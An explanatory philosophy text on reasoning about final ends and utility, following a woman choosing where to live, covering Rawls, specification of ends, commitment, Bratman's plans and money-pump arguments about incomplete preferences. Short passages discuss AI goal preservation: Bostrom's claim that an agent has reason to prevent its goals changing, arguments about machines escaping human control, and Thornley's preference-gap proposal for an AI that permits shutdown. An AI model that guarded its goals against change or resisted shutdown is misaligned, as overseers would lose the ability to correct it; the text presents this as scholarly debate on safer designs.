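When counting fails, a person can try describing her aims more exactly. The traveller may realize that she wants to study certain styles of art, and that Paris is at least as good as Rome for all of them. Mara may find that she goes to the mountains mainly for hard exercise away from her desk, and that she could get this in town. But this doesn't always work. Rawls admits that someone who wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum may be stuck.

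She can also ask where her desires came from. Rawls mentions desires that arise from accidental associations or from a reaction to earlier deprivation. If Mara dreads the town because she was miserable at school there, noticing this may make her dread it less. Rawls also suggests keeping options open when one doesn't yet know what one will want. The mountains will still be there next year, and probably the book will too, but her father may not be. Other things being equal, this favours the town, and Mara can see that without estimating any amount of satisfaction. Other things might not be equal if her publisher is about to cancel the contract.

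If several plans are still left, Rawls thinks that Mara must choose by her own knowledge of what she wants and how much she wants it. He can allow this despite Korsgaard's difficulty about weights, where she argued that the strength of a desire is a poor measure of its importance, because he doesn't ask Mara to add up the strengths of her desires. She considers them only after criticizing the desires themselves, and only to choose between plans that have passed the other tests. Rawls doesn't think that she would do better by maximizing her expected balance of satisfaction, because she would still have to judge how important her various ends are.

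### Rawls against dominant ends

Rawls understands why people want a dominant end. They want a method of choosing that a person can apply for herself, that works in every case, and that always finds the best option if she has enough information and can do the calculations. If everything Mara wanted were a means to one end, she would have such a method, at least in principle.

Rawls thinks that having a dominant end requires too great a sacrifice, because the self is then "disfigured and put in the service of one of its ends". A dominant end has absolute priority, so a person who has one never sacrifices any of it for anything else. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, held that people should prefer health to sickness or riches to poverty only to the extent that this serves God and saves their souls. If the book were Mara's dominant end, her father's illness would matter to her only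 as a threat to her writing.

Rawls argues that happiness cannot be the dominant end, because people are happy when they are successfully carrying out a rational plan and have good reason to expect this to continue, so they need the plan first. He also rejects pleasure, though it seems more promising because people take pleasure in all sorts of activities and a hedonist need not be a fanatic about any of them. If pleasure is a particular feeling, definite enough to measure, he argues, then caring only about that feeling is just as unbalanced as caring only about power.

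He adds that pleasant feelings differ in kind, intensity and length, and that a person must also weigh them against pains. The poet Petrarch thought that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain. Anyone who agrees with Petrarch is comparing pleasures with pains by a standard that cannot come from pleasure alone.

This second objection is stronger, because it applies even to someone who accepts pleasure as the only aim. The charge of imbalance relies on a judgement about what a human life should be like, which a convinced hedonist or Jesuit may not share. Rawls concedes that living for one end doesn't violate the counting principles. A collector who cared only about how many stamps he owned would have an exact method of choice. But ends broad enough to be plausible, such as pleasure or the service of God, tend to need the same kind of judgement that they were meant to replace.

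### Making ends more specific

When Mara describes an aim more exactly, she may also be deciding what the aim is. In the 1970s David Wiggins pointed out that many ends are too vague for anyone to look for means to them. Someone who wants an interesting holiday has no use for a train timetable until she has worked out what would make a holiday interesting. Working that out is reasoning about an end, but it doesn't start from a further end. Aurel Kolnai had already argued that deliberation is about ends, against Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means, not ends.

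Henry Richardson developed the idea into a theory in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* (1994). In his theory, a person specifies an end by adding details about when, where or how to pursue it, so that achieving the more specific end is a way of achieving the original one. Garver, reviewing the book, lists some familiar maxims that would make such a theory impossible, including Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions.

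Suppose that the cottage is two hours by train from her father's town. Mara might revise her ends as follows:

| Original end | More specific end |
|---|---|
| Finish the book | write from Monday to Friday until there is a full draft |
| Look after her father | be there each weekend, and arrange help on weekdays |
| Go on climbing | spend two weeks in the mountains in September |

She can now live in the cottage and pursue all three ends without having to work out how many pages a visit to her father is worth.

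But she could have specified her ends differently. She should live in town if looking after her father means being there every evening, but she can live in the village if it means telephoning on Sundays. A person who may add any details she likes to her ends can find support for whatever she already wanted to do.

*Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a dissertation on Aristotle, argues that a person should specify an end so that it fits best with all her other ends, and that trained perception of her situation helps her notice which of those ends are involved. Ends that fit together can support each other as well as avoid conflict. If Mara's book is about the mill where her father worked, her weekends with him will help her write it, and the book will give them something to talk about.

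The original end also limits how Mara can specify it. If she wants to look after her father because he is lonely and unsteady on his feet, calling him on Sundays is a bad specification. So she can be wrong about what her end requires, even though she didn't derive that end from anything else.

This makes specification much less arbitrary, but two sets of specific ends might still fit together equally well. There is also no formula for how well ends fit together. Richardson, quoted by Garver, denies that practical reasoning can be usefully formalized as having a logic of its own.

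Another difficulty is that the best fit may not last. According to *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), coherence cannot be enough for rationality, because a small change in circumstances can radically change which set of goals is most coherent. If the railway cancels the Saturday train, Mara's ends may fit together best in town, and when the train returns, they may fit best at the cottage again. A person who always followed the best fit could end up moving back and forth repeatedly.

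### The end of finding ends

Specification starts from an existing end and doesn't explain how people come to have entirely new ones. David Schmidtz proposed an answer in his 1994 article *Choosing Ends*. He noticed that people can have the end of acquiring other ends, and called such an end maieutic, after the Greek word for midwifery.

Suppose that Mara, at twenty, wanted a vocation, tried several things and settled on writing. Settling on something was a means to her maieutic end, which she achieved once she had a vocation. But she can write because she cares about her books rather than in order to have a vocation, just as a man who was looking for someone to love can come to love a particular woman for herself.

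This shows how a person can have a reason to choose an end and still pursue that end for its own sake, because the reason is for the act of choosing. It also avoids the regress argument's awkward assumption that a reason for adopting an end must turn the end into a means.

Mara's end of having a vocation gave her a reason to choose something, but not necessarily writing. It also ruled out ends that couldn't hold her interest for more than a week. Now that she has three ends and too little time, searching for more ends will not help her rank them. A new search may help her if her father dies, because she will have lost one of the things around which she organized her life.

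A maieutic end is therefore a poor candidate for a master end. Mara achieves it when she has found something worth doing, and after that she can't use it to decide how much of one pursuit to give up for another.

### Commitment where reasons run out

Suppose Mara has examined her desires and specified her ends, and still has good reasons for both the cottage and the town. Joseph Raz thinks this is normal for a rational person. On his view, reasons often make several options eligible without requiring any of them. Mara can then choose the town for the reasons that favor it, even though they do not defeat the reasons for the cottage.

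Ruth Chang thinks that Mara can create a reason as well as choose. Chang distinguishes the reasons that a person's situation gives her from those she creates by an act of will. If the given reasons do not settle the matter, Mara can commit herself to one of them, for example that her father would have company in the evenings. This commitment gives her a new reason to go to town, and she may then have more reason to go there than to the cottage.

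Chang contrasts this with drifting. Mara might end up in town because she missed the deadline for renting the cottage, without taking a stand on what matters to her. Tossing a coin could also get her there. But if she stays because she has committed herself to being there for her father, she has a reason to behave differently in town, perhaps by eating with him instead of working through the evening.

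Reath gives commitment a similar role but doesn't limit it to cases where other reasons fail to settle the choice. He compares it with lawmaking and promising, using an analysis from Raz. People have good reasons to get their cars inspected, such as safety. When a legislature requires inspections, people acquire a further reason, which doesn't depend on those benefits and which rules out some excuses, such as the cost. Similarly, once Mara has made it her end to look after her father, not feeling like it today is no longer a good reason to stay away.

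### Whether such choices are arbitrary

Hegel thought that choosing among given impulses is arbitrary, and his objection seems to apply here. If Mara had a decisive reason to choose the town, her commitment was unnecessary. If she had none, it is hard to see what makes her choice better than a whim. Reath reports a related objection from the philosopher Donald Regan, who argues that rational choice makes no sense without standards independent of the choice.

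But Mara can have a reason to choose the town without having a decisive reason to choose it over the cottage. If she chooses the town, she can explain that her father is ill and would like her company. Someone who moved to a town picked at random from an atlas could not give this kind of explanation. So her choice is arbitrary only in the sense that she could also have defended a different one.

Chang's account does not remove this remaining arbitrariness. The new reason exists only after Mara commits herself, so it cannot be her reason for choosing that commitment over another. Chang's account is more useful for explaining why Mara may afterwards be right to treat the matter as settled.

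Reath answers Regan by denying that choosing an end makes it good. He thinks an end must already have features that make it worth choosing. He takes his test for these features from Thomas Hill, who thinks a person choosing an end should ask whether she will be satisfied, on reflection and at different times in her life, with what the choice makes of her. If Mara can already tell that at sixty she would be ashamed of having left her father alone, she has found something wrong with the cottage that doesn't depend on how strong her present desires are. But she might be able to live with either choice, and then the test won't decide between them.

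A defender of a master end faces the same problem because, as Rawls observes, a person must choose even a dominant end from among many possibilities. If Mara decides to maximize pleasure, someone can ask why she chose pleasure rather than knowledge. She could avoid the question only by showing that reason requires a particular master end, which the earlier arguments failed to establish.

Some arbitrariness may also be harmless. Rawls thinks that once justice determines what people owe one another, each person's life need not have a single correct plan. This is convincing for Mara's choice between writing and climbing. It is less comforting for her father, who would lose his company because of a decision that could just as well have gone the other way. If he has a right to her help, that right limits the plans she may choose, even if she commits herself to the book.

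### Ends that a person can drop

If Mara can give up an end whenever she likes, it may seem not to bind her at all. If she promises her brother that she will visit, only he can release her, but she can release herself from an end she has adopted. So she could abandon the end of looking after her father, stay in bed and break no requirement.

Reath accepts that people may revise their ends, and that losing interest in an end can be a reason to give it up. But he thinks losing interest doesn't excuse neglecting an end one still has. Mara may give up the end of caring for her father, but while she keeps it, she must not ignore it whenever visiting him is inconvenient. This is a real requirement, and many people violate it, for example by planning to learn Italian and never studying. But it is a weak one, because Mara can always meet it by giving up the end.

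Michael Bratman's account of planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains why an agent should not give up a plan too easily. People have little time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate what they do today with what they and others will do later. Plans help with this only if they are fairly stable. Once Mara has decided on the town, she can give up the lease on the cottage, and her brother can stop looking for a carer. If she reopened the question every morning, neither of them could rely on her decision.

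On this account, Mara needs sensible habits about when to reconsider her plan. She should think again if she learns that her father has recovered or would rather live alone, but a dull afternoon doesn't give her new information of this kind. Such habits would also help with changing coherence, because they would let her stay at the cottage through a short interruption to the trains, even if the town would briefly have suited her ends better.

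Someone might still ask why Mara should follow a generally useful habit when she would lose nothing by breaking it. In later work Bratman answered that people who want to govern their own lives over time have a reason to let their past decisions guide them. This resembles Korsgaard's argument for balancing, since someone who keeps reversing her decisions is hardly more unified than a heap of projects. Bratman's answer is less persuasive for someone who doesn't care about governing her life this way.

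Bratman also saw a danger in saying that decisions create reasons. Suppose Mara foolishly decides to spend the year in the village while her father is dying. If the decision gave her an ordinary reason to go, she could make a bad choice better just by making it, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Bratman avoids this by treating a plan mainly as a framework for further deliberation. Once Mara plans to go to the village, she has to work out how to get there and rule out options that don't fit, but planning to go doesn't make the village a better choice.

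Reath thinks his account escapes the objection because his reasons of commitment add nothing to the merits of an end. Chang can answer that a person can create new reasons only when the given ones have run out, so Mara cannot use her will to rescue a plan that her father's illness has already defeated. Both replies seem to work, but they also mean that commitment can't correct mistakes in the comparison that came before it.

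Writers on artificial intelligence similarly disagree about whether a machine could revise its own ends. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it keeps them, and so usually has a reason to prevent them from changing. He also holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning roughly skill in prediction, planning and finding means to ends, is compatible with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, replies that a machine with a general understanding of the world could revise its final goal. A machine told to make paper clips would have to decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip, and it would also evaluate the goal by whatever values it recognized. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*,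 distinguish general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, from purely instrumental intelligence. They argue that a standard argument for the danger of advanced AI needs general intelligence to show that machines could escape human control, but instrumental intelligence to show that they could have any goal. The distinction is useful, but an agent that can question its goal need not have a reason to change it. Totschnig's argument requires the machine to care whether its goal is valid, and Bostrom could reply that a machine might understand this question without caring about the answer.

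### Whether a plan is itself a master end

Rawls rejects dominant ends but describes happiness as an inclusive end, because the plan a happy person carries out contains and orders many aims. He may therefore seem to have reintroduced a master end in the form of happiness.

But Mara makes her plan by settling conflicts among her ends, so she can't use the plan to settle those conflicts. Once she has made it, she can use it to settle smaller ones. If friends invite her to climb on a weekend she has set aside for her father, she can decline because the trip doesn't fit her plan. The plan works as a master end for these small conflicts, but only because she has already settled the large ones.

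It also matters whether an end is worth pursuing because it belongs to the plan. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard (1986) rejects a reading of Aristotle on which happiness is an efficient plan for realizing one's other ends, and each of those ends is justified because it belongs to the best set of compatible ends. On her reading, Aristotle thought one activity, contemplation, makes human life worth choosing and gives other ends their value.

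Rawls's plan needn't justify ends in the way Korsgaard describes. Mara can leave climbing out of her plan and still regard it as worth doing, just as she can when she leaves it out of the maximum compossible set.

Coherence is better understood as a standard for revising the ends one already cares about than as something to maximize. It could become a master end if a person tried to get as much of it as possible. But the easiest way for Mara to make her ends coherent would be to stop caring about her father and the mountains, which nobody would recommend. Likewise, a person could avoid inconsistent beliefs by believing almost nothing, but philosophers who say that beliefs should be consistent aren't recommending that.

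Someone who reasons in Richardson's way may still have an inclusive master end. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* extends specification to ultimate ends and describes how a person can gradually work out the content of an end that guides the others. If Mara's guiding end is a good life, she may discover while specifying it that such a life must include regular time with her father. She would then have a master end, but its content would have come from the deliberation she hoped it would guide.

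None of this yet gives Mara a utility function. Rawls assumes that a rational person can compare any two plans and that her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. But he thinks that a utility function only records the results of deliberation and doesn't explain how a person reached them. Mara's decision to live in town may not even give a theorist a full ranking to record. It fits utilities of 3 for the town, 2 for the cottage and 1 for the village, but also 3, 1 and 2. She may never have compared the cottage with the village, because she didn't need to.

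## Whether consistent choice requires a single complete ranking

When Mara chose the town, she left the cottage and the village unranked, so nobody could yet write down her utility function. Some decision theorists think she ought to have one. They rely on a theorem about which preferences a utility function can represent, and they argue that people with any other preferences would, in some situation, knowingly pay for what they could have kept for free.

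### The theorem and its four axioms

The theorem is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and it concerns preferences between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as the certainty of a year in town, or an even chance of the town or the village. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses four axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences:

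1. Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.

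If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … ≥ q₁u(y₁) + q₂u(y₂) + …

Here the x's are the possible outcomes of X and the p's are their probabilities, and likewise for Y. Conversely, an agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function.

Suppose Mara does rank all three places, and that comparing them with lotteries, as with the three holidays, gives the town a utility of 1, the cottage 0.6 and the village 0. Then she likes the cottage exactly as much as a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the town and a 0.4 chance of the village.

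Mara now faces an even chance of the cottage or the village. By independence, she can replace the cottage with the lottery she likes equally well, which makes her chance of the town 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. So the offer has a utility of 0.3, the average of the cottage's 0.6 and the village's 0. The axioms commit her to valuing gambles by their average utility, so she doesn't have to assume this at the start.

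The theorem fixes u except for its zero and its unit, which are as arbitrary as they were for the holidays. Squaring the numbers, for example, would misrepresent Mara's preferences. The three places would stay in order, at 1, 0.36 and 0, but an even chance of the town or the village would average 0.5 and so rank above the cottage, which she prefers to that gamble.

### Money pumps against cycles

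Gustafsson tries to show that reason requires these axioms by constructing money pumps. He imagines a new professor in 1955 who is considering three contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A. The dean offers to exchange it for C if she gives him $20, then C for B for another $20, then B for A for another $20, and she accepts each time. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

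If she knew that the dean would make only these three offers, she could protect herself. She would realize that once she held B, she would pay to get A back, so exchanging C for B would leave her with A and less money. Since she prefers C to that, she would keep C.

But the dean can still exploit her by announcing a different series of offers, which ends as soon as she accepts one. He will first offer to let her keep A for $20. If she refuses, he will offer B for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer C for A. She knows that she would accept C if he offered it, because she prefers it to A. When he offers B, she will therefore be choosing between B and C, and she will take B. So at the start she is choosing between A less $20 and B, and she will pay if she prefers A to B by more than $20, even though she could keep A for free by refusing every offer.

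Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump of this kind to answer an objection to reasoning backwards, which is that an agent who has just chosen irrationally has less reason to trust her later choices. In their pump, the agent needs to trust her later choices only at points she can reach without having chosen irrationally.

The professor could object that having A after paying for it is different from just having A with $20 less, perhaps because the payment is humiliating. Gustafsson replies that two outcomes count as different only if someone can rationally care about the difference, so his argument relies on the same kind of judgement as the case of the nephews and the watch.

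Few deans behave like this, but Gustafsson thinks that whether a person's preferences are rational can't depend on whom she happens to meet. The argument is convincing because the professor knows everything the dean knows and reasons correctly, so the fault seems to lie in her preferences.

### The small-improvement argument

Mara's preferences already avoid cycles, since she prefers the town to the other two places and has no preference between those two. Completeness is more demanding, but it requires only that she would reach a ranking of any two options if she compared them, not that she has already compared every pair. Gustafsson likens this to a calculator, which can work out a sum when someone asks without having stored the answer to every sum.

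Suppose that before she chose the town, she compared it at length with the village and preferred neither. She might have been indifferent, which means that she considered them exactly equal. Or she might have had a gap in her ranking, which means that she neither preferred one nor considered them equal. The small-improvement argument helps to tell these apart:

1. Mara prefers neither the town nor the village.
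2. She prefers the village with 100 euros to the village without it.
3. If she were indifferent between the town and the village, she would therefore prefer the village with 100 euros to the town.
4. She doesn't prefer the village with 100 euros to the town.
5. So she is not indifferent between the town and the village.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling, and the person has no precise way of trading pay against fulfillment. Adding a dollar a year to the lawyer's salary is unlikely to settle the choice. They note that Raz called this insensitivity to small improvements the "mark of incommensurability".

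Mara might still be stuck after the infallible adviser had told her everything that would happen in each place, so she may not just be ignorant of which place is better for her. A more serious alternative is that her preferences are indeterminate rather than incomplete. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) distinguishes these interpretations of a similar choice, between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. If the person's preferences are incomplete, neither career ranks at least as high as the other. If they are indeterminate, there may be no fact about where each career belongs in the ranking, just as there is no fact about exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. The small-improvement argument doesn't by itself rule out indeterminacy.

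It also depends on transitivity, which step 3 uses. In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens work out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal a gap. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and may reveal one only if the ranking is complete. Mara's case suggests why. If her ranking were complete, she would have to be indifferent between the town and the village both with and without the 100 euros, even though she prefers having the money. This would violate transitivity, but a gap does not.

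### A money pump against gaps

Suppose Mara has a lease in town and can't rank living in town against living in the village, even if living in town costs her 100 euros. A landlord offers to exchange her lease for one in the village. She doesn't prefer the town, so she accepts. He then offers to return her old lease for 100 euros. She doesn't prefer the village to the town with 100 euros less, so she accepts again. She now has the lease she started with and 100 euros less, although she never accepted anything she liked less than what she had.

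Unlike the professor, Mara didn't have to accept. She could have stayed in the village, and then the landlord would merely have exchanged one lease for another. Gustafsson admits that this isn't a reliable way to exploit people. But he thinks that it shows something about what Mara may do:

1. It is irrational for her to knowingly pay 100 euros for a lease that she could have kept.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
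3. Her choice to pay was not irrational, because by then she could only choose between the village and the town with 100 euros less, and she preferred neither.
4. So if she pays, her earlier choice to leave the town was irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later.
6. So it was irrational for her to leave the town, even if she would have stayed in the village.

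Gustafsson therefore thinks that agents with gaps should be cautious. They should not give up an option if they might later end up with something worse than it, without any chance of something better. He then constructs a pump that exploits this caution. The landlord announces four offers, which he will make in order until Mara accepts one:

| Offer | What Mara gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | the town, less 100 euros |
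| 2 | the town, less 200 euros |
| 3 | the village |
| 4 | the village, less 100 euros |

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the town and pays nothing. Suppose she can't rank the town against the village even when one of them costs her up to 200 euros. At offer 4, she might then choose either the town or the village at a cost of 100 euros. So if she refuses the free village at offer 3, she might end up paying for the village, and she can't get anything she prefers to having it free. Because she is cautious, she would accept offer 3.

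At offer 2, she would therefore be choosing between the town less 200 euros and the village. She can't rank these, so she might choose either. If she refuses offer 1, then, she might lose 200 euros instead of 100, and she can't get anything she prefers to the town less 100 euros. Being cautious, she pays the landlord 100 euros at once.

This is odd, because Mara knows she can refuse every offer without going against her preferences. She pays 100 euros to protect herself from paying 200, when nobody can make her pay either. The absurdity might show that her gap is irrational, as Gustafsson thinks, or that she shouldn't have been so cautious.

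### Refusing what is worse than an option already turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) defends Mara. He is responding to writers on AI safety who often cite "coherence theorems". These supposedly show that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one. He argues that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but it doesn't show that anything bad happens to an agent with other preferences. Showing that requires further assumptions, and Thornley thinks at least one of the assumptions in the money pump arguments is probably false.

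Step 3 of Gustafsson's argument depends on the assumption that only the options still open can affect which choice is rational. If past options can also matter, Mara can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After she exchanges the town for the village, she won't accept the town less 100 euros, because she has already turned down the town without that cost.

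The policy also protects her from the four offers. Suppose she refuses to pay 100 euros for the town. She then won't pay 200 euros for it, because she has just refused a better offer. She may accept or refuse the free village, but if she refuses it, she won't pay 100 euros for it afterwards. So she ends up in the town or the village and has lost nothing. Since she can predict this, she has no reason to pay the landlord at the start.

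Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, supports this kind of defence with formal results. Thornley's proposal for building an AI system that lets people shut it down relies on gaps in the system's preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that such gaps would lead the system to choose strategies strictly worse than others available to it, and Petersen denies this.

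### What the policy costs

Mara can follow the policy only if she remembers which options she has turned down. Two people with the same preferences and options may then have to choose differently. If Mara's friend has always lived in the village, the policy allows her to pay 100 euros to move to town, but it doesn't allow Mara to, because Mara used to have a lease there.

Gustafsson thinks this makes Mara like someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. The town without the extra cost is no longer available, so it shouldn't affect what she does now. But the filmgoer would prefer to leave, whereas Mara has no preference between her remaining options. If her preferences are transitive, the policy never requires her to choose the worse of two options. Suppose she prefers X to Y, and the policy rules out X because it is worse than Z, which she turned down. Then Y is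 worse than Z too, so the policy also rules out Y.

Another problem is that the policy may rule out every option. If a landslide destroys Mara's room in the village, she may have to choose between paying 100 euros to return to town and sleeping on her brother's sofa. Both may be worse than the lease she gave up, but she has to sleep somewhere. She needs an exception for cases where every option is ruled out, and she should pay if she prefers that to the sofa. The exception doesn't make her vulnerable to the landlord's announced offers, because she can always keep what she has. Gustafsson agrees that losing money because of unforeseeable events need not be a sign of irrationality.

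The policy may also gradually remove her freedom to choose. Once Mara has given up the town, she can't accept it at a higher cost. If she later refuses a 50-euro bonus to return to town, she can't accept 40 euros either. After enough of these choices, she may behave just as if she had an exact price for living in the village. Philosophers and AI researchers call this process trammelling. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that his proposal seemed to make all the trammelling happen at the start instead of gradually.

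This could be a serious problem for someone designing a machine to have permanent gaps in its preferences. It matters less to Mara, who only wants to avoid wasting money. If her choices eventually look like those of someone with a complete ranking, part of that ranking will have come from the order of the offers she received and how she happened to respond, so she could not have used it to make her first choice.

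Gustafsson could accept all this and insist that past options are irrelevant. But people who are less sure of this have a reason to treat gaps differently from cycles. Mara's policy doesn't require her to choose against her preferences, while the professor who prefers C to A can keep A only by refusing something she would rather have. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles, though they think it far from clear that gaps are rational. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, describes completeness as neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible, and develops an account of rational choice without it.

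### Independence and continuity

Even if a rational agent's ranking can have gaps, it might have to satisfy the other axioms. Gustafsson also gives a money-pump argument for independence. Suppose that someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she may get nothing either way and the larger prize is better. These preferences seem reasonable, but they violate independence, because each option in the second pair is a two-in-three chance of an option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing.

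Suppose she has a lottery ticket that gives her nothing if a die lands on 5 or 6, and otherwise an even chance of $3 million. Before the roll, a dealer offers to leave her alone if she pays him $100. If she refuses and the die lands on 1 to 4, he will offer her a certain $1 million for the ticket. She knows that she would accept, so refusing to pay now would mean choosing a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers the ticket, even if it costs $100, so she pays to prevent the offer. But she could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing to pay and then refusing to sell.

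The ticket holder could also resolve in advance to refuse the million. This is harder to defend than Mara's policy, which only requires her to remember what she turned down. When the time comes, the ticket holder will prefer the million to an even chance of $3 million, so she will have to act against her own preference.

Gustafsson's argument for continuity is not quite a money pump. Mara violates continuity if she thinks her father's safety always comes before her book. She would then rather leave the book unfinished, with her father safe, than finish it at any risk, however small, of making him slightly less safe. Few people live like this, since even a trip to the library means leaving him alone for an hour. But it would be surprising if such devotion were wrong only because a single number couldn't represent it.

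### Sets of utility functions

Decision theorists can also use a utility function to represent an agent with gaps in its ranking. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable versions of the other axioms, some utility function gives a higher expected utility to whichever option the agent prefers. But the agent need not prefer the option with the higher expected utility, because the function also assigns numbers to options that the agent can't rank against each other.

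Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that using a set of utility functions avoids this. By their theorem, the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility. If some functions give X the higher expected utility and others give it to Y, the agent leaves the two unranked.

An example from Francis and Gustafsson shows how this works. A person has a job offer and must choose between different combinations of salary and holiday. Suppose that she values both in proportion to their amount, but can say only that a day of holiday is worth somewhere between $1,000 and $4,000 to her. The table gives the utilities at these two extremes, in thousands of dollars:

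| Package | If a day is worth $1,000 | If a day is worth $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $160,000 and 35 days | 195 | 300 |
| $100,000 and 55 days | 155 | 320 |
| $200,000 and 5 days | 205 | 220 |
| even chance of the previous two | 180 | 270 |

She can't rank $160,000 and 35 days against either of the other definite packages, because the two functions give opposite rankings. But she prefers it to an even chance of those two packages, because it has a higher value than the gamble on every function. On average the gamble gives her only $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse in both respects. So she can have a definite preference without having an exact price for a day of holiday.

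Francis and Gustafsson use a similar point to resolve a puzzle about gaps. Suppose that Mara can choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| without a bonus | town | village |
| with a bonus | village and 100 euros | town and 100 euros |

However the coin lands, she can't rank what she would get from one gamble against what she would get from the other. This may suggest that she is free to choose either. But every utility function in her set favours the bonus, since

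½u(village and 100 euros) + ½u(town and 100 euros) > ½u(town) + ½u(village).

Francis and Gustafsson agree that she should take the bonus, because it gives her the same chances of better outcomes. They argue that it doesn't matter which side of the coin goes with which place.

The set need not contain a separate function for each of Mara's desires, and more than one set can represent the same preferences. For example, adding an average of two functions in the set doesn't change the preferences it represents, because any option that scores higher than another on both functions also scores higher on their average. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, extends the approach to agents whose probabilities are also imprecise, and again gets a set of functions instead of one.

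### Utility as a description and utility as an end

Suppose Gustafsson is right that reason requires Mara to have a complete ranking that satisfies the other axioms. With such a ranking, she would have a utility function, but it wouldn't follow that she had a master end. The philosopher John Broome has argued that economists should use "utility" only for the value of a function that represents preferences, and not also for a person's good. On this usage, the town has more utility because Mara prefers it, so its utility doesn't explain her preference.

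The theorem also places no requirement on how she forms her preferences. She could fill a gap by thinking about her overall satisfaction, but she could equally well toss a coin, as long as the result fitted the axioms and she stuck to it. Either way, the landlord could no longer exploit her. So even a successful money pump against gaps would not show that overall satisfaction should settle them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly observe that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, for people or machines, and they think that people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

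Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, goes further and argues that utility can't be an end that every rational agent has above all others. If utility is whatever an agent pursues, the claim that everyone pursues it is empty. Piper imagines Reginald, a mole whose task is to make a local government office as inefficient as possible. He does this efficiently, by persuading his superiors to introduce useless forms. Saying that Reginald maximizes utility adds nothing to saying that he is good at what he is trying to do.

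If maximizing utility is instead a definite end, Piper thinks making it absolute leads to inconsistency. On the model she criticizes, ranking an end first means judging that pursuing it means giving up less, all things considered, than pursuing the alternatives. An agent can make this judgement about maximizing utility only if it could give up that end for another. But if every rational agent must have the end, no rational agent can give it up.

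This is a good objection to the view that all rational ranking consists in comparing costs and benefits. It is less effective against someone like Green, who could say that the master end comes from the nature of a rational agent and doesn't have to compare favorably with other ends. Piper's conclusion is also limited, since she accepts that people sometimes aim to maximize utility and doesn't object to economists' use of the formal theory for markets.

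Treating utility as an end could also change how Mara regards her father. Piper points out that a person who would pursue friendship only because it made her happy values it as a means and not for itself, even if it always makes her happy. Similarly, if Mara looks after her father only on the condition that doing so maximizes her utility, Piper would say that her commitment to him can't be central to who she is. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that such a commitment could be wholehearted if the person was confident that the condition would always hold. Mara's father might still want to know what she would do if it didn't. But he has no reason to worry about a utility function that only describes her preferences, since she could have one while caring about him for his own sake.

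## Combining several desires into one utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that Mara would have a utility function if she had a complete ranking that met the axioms. She still needs a rule for getting such a ranking from her three desires, and a reason to use that rule instead of another.

### Scores and weights

The most familiar rule is to score each option on each desire, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The utility of a place *x* is then

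u(*x*) = *w*₁ × book(*x*) + *w*₂ × father(*x*) + *w*₃ × climbing(*x*).

Suppose Mara scores each place out of 10 for how well it would satisfy each desire, and gives all three desires a weight of 1:

| Place | Book | Father | Climbing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Town | 6 | 10 | 1 | 17 |
| Village | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |

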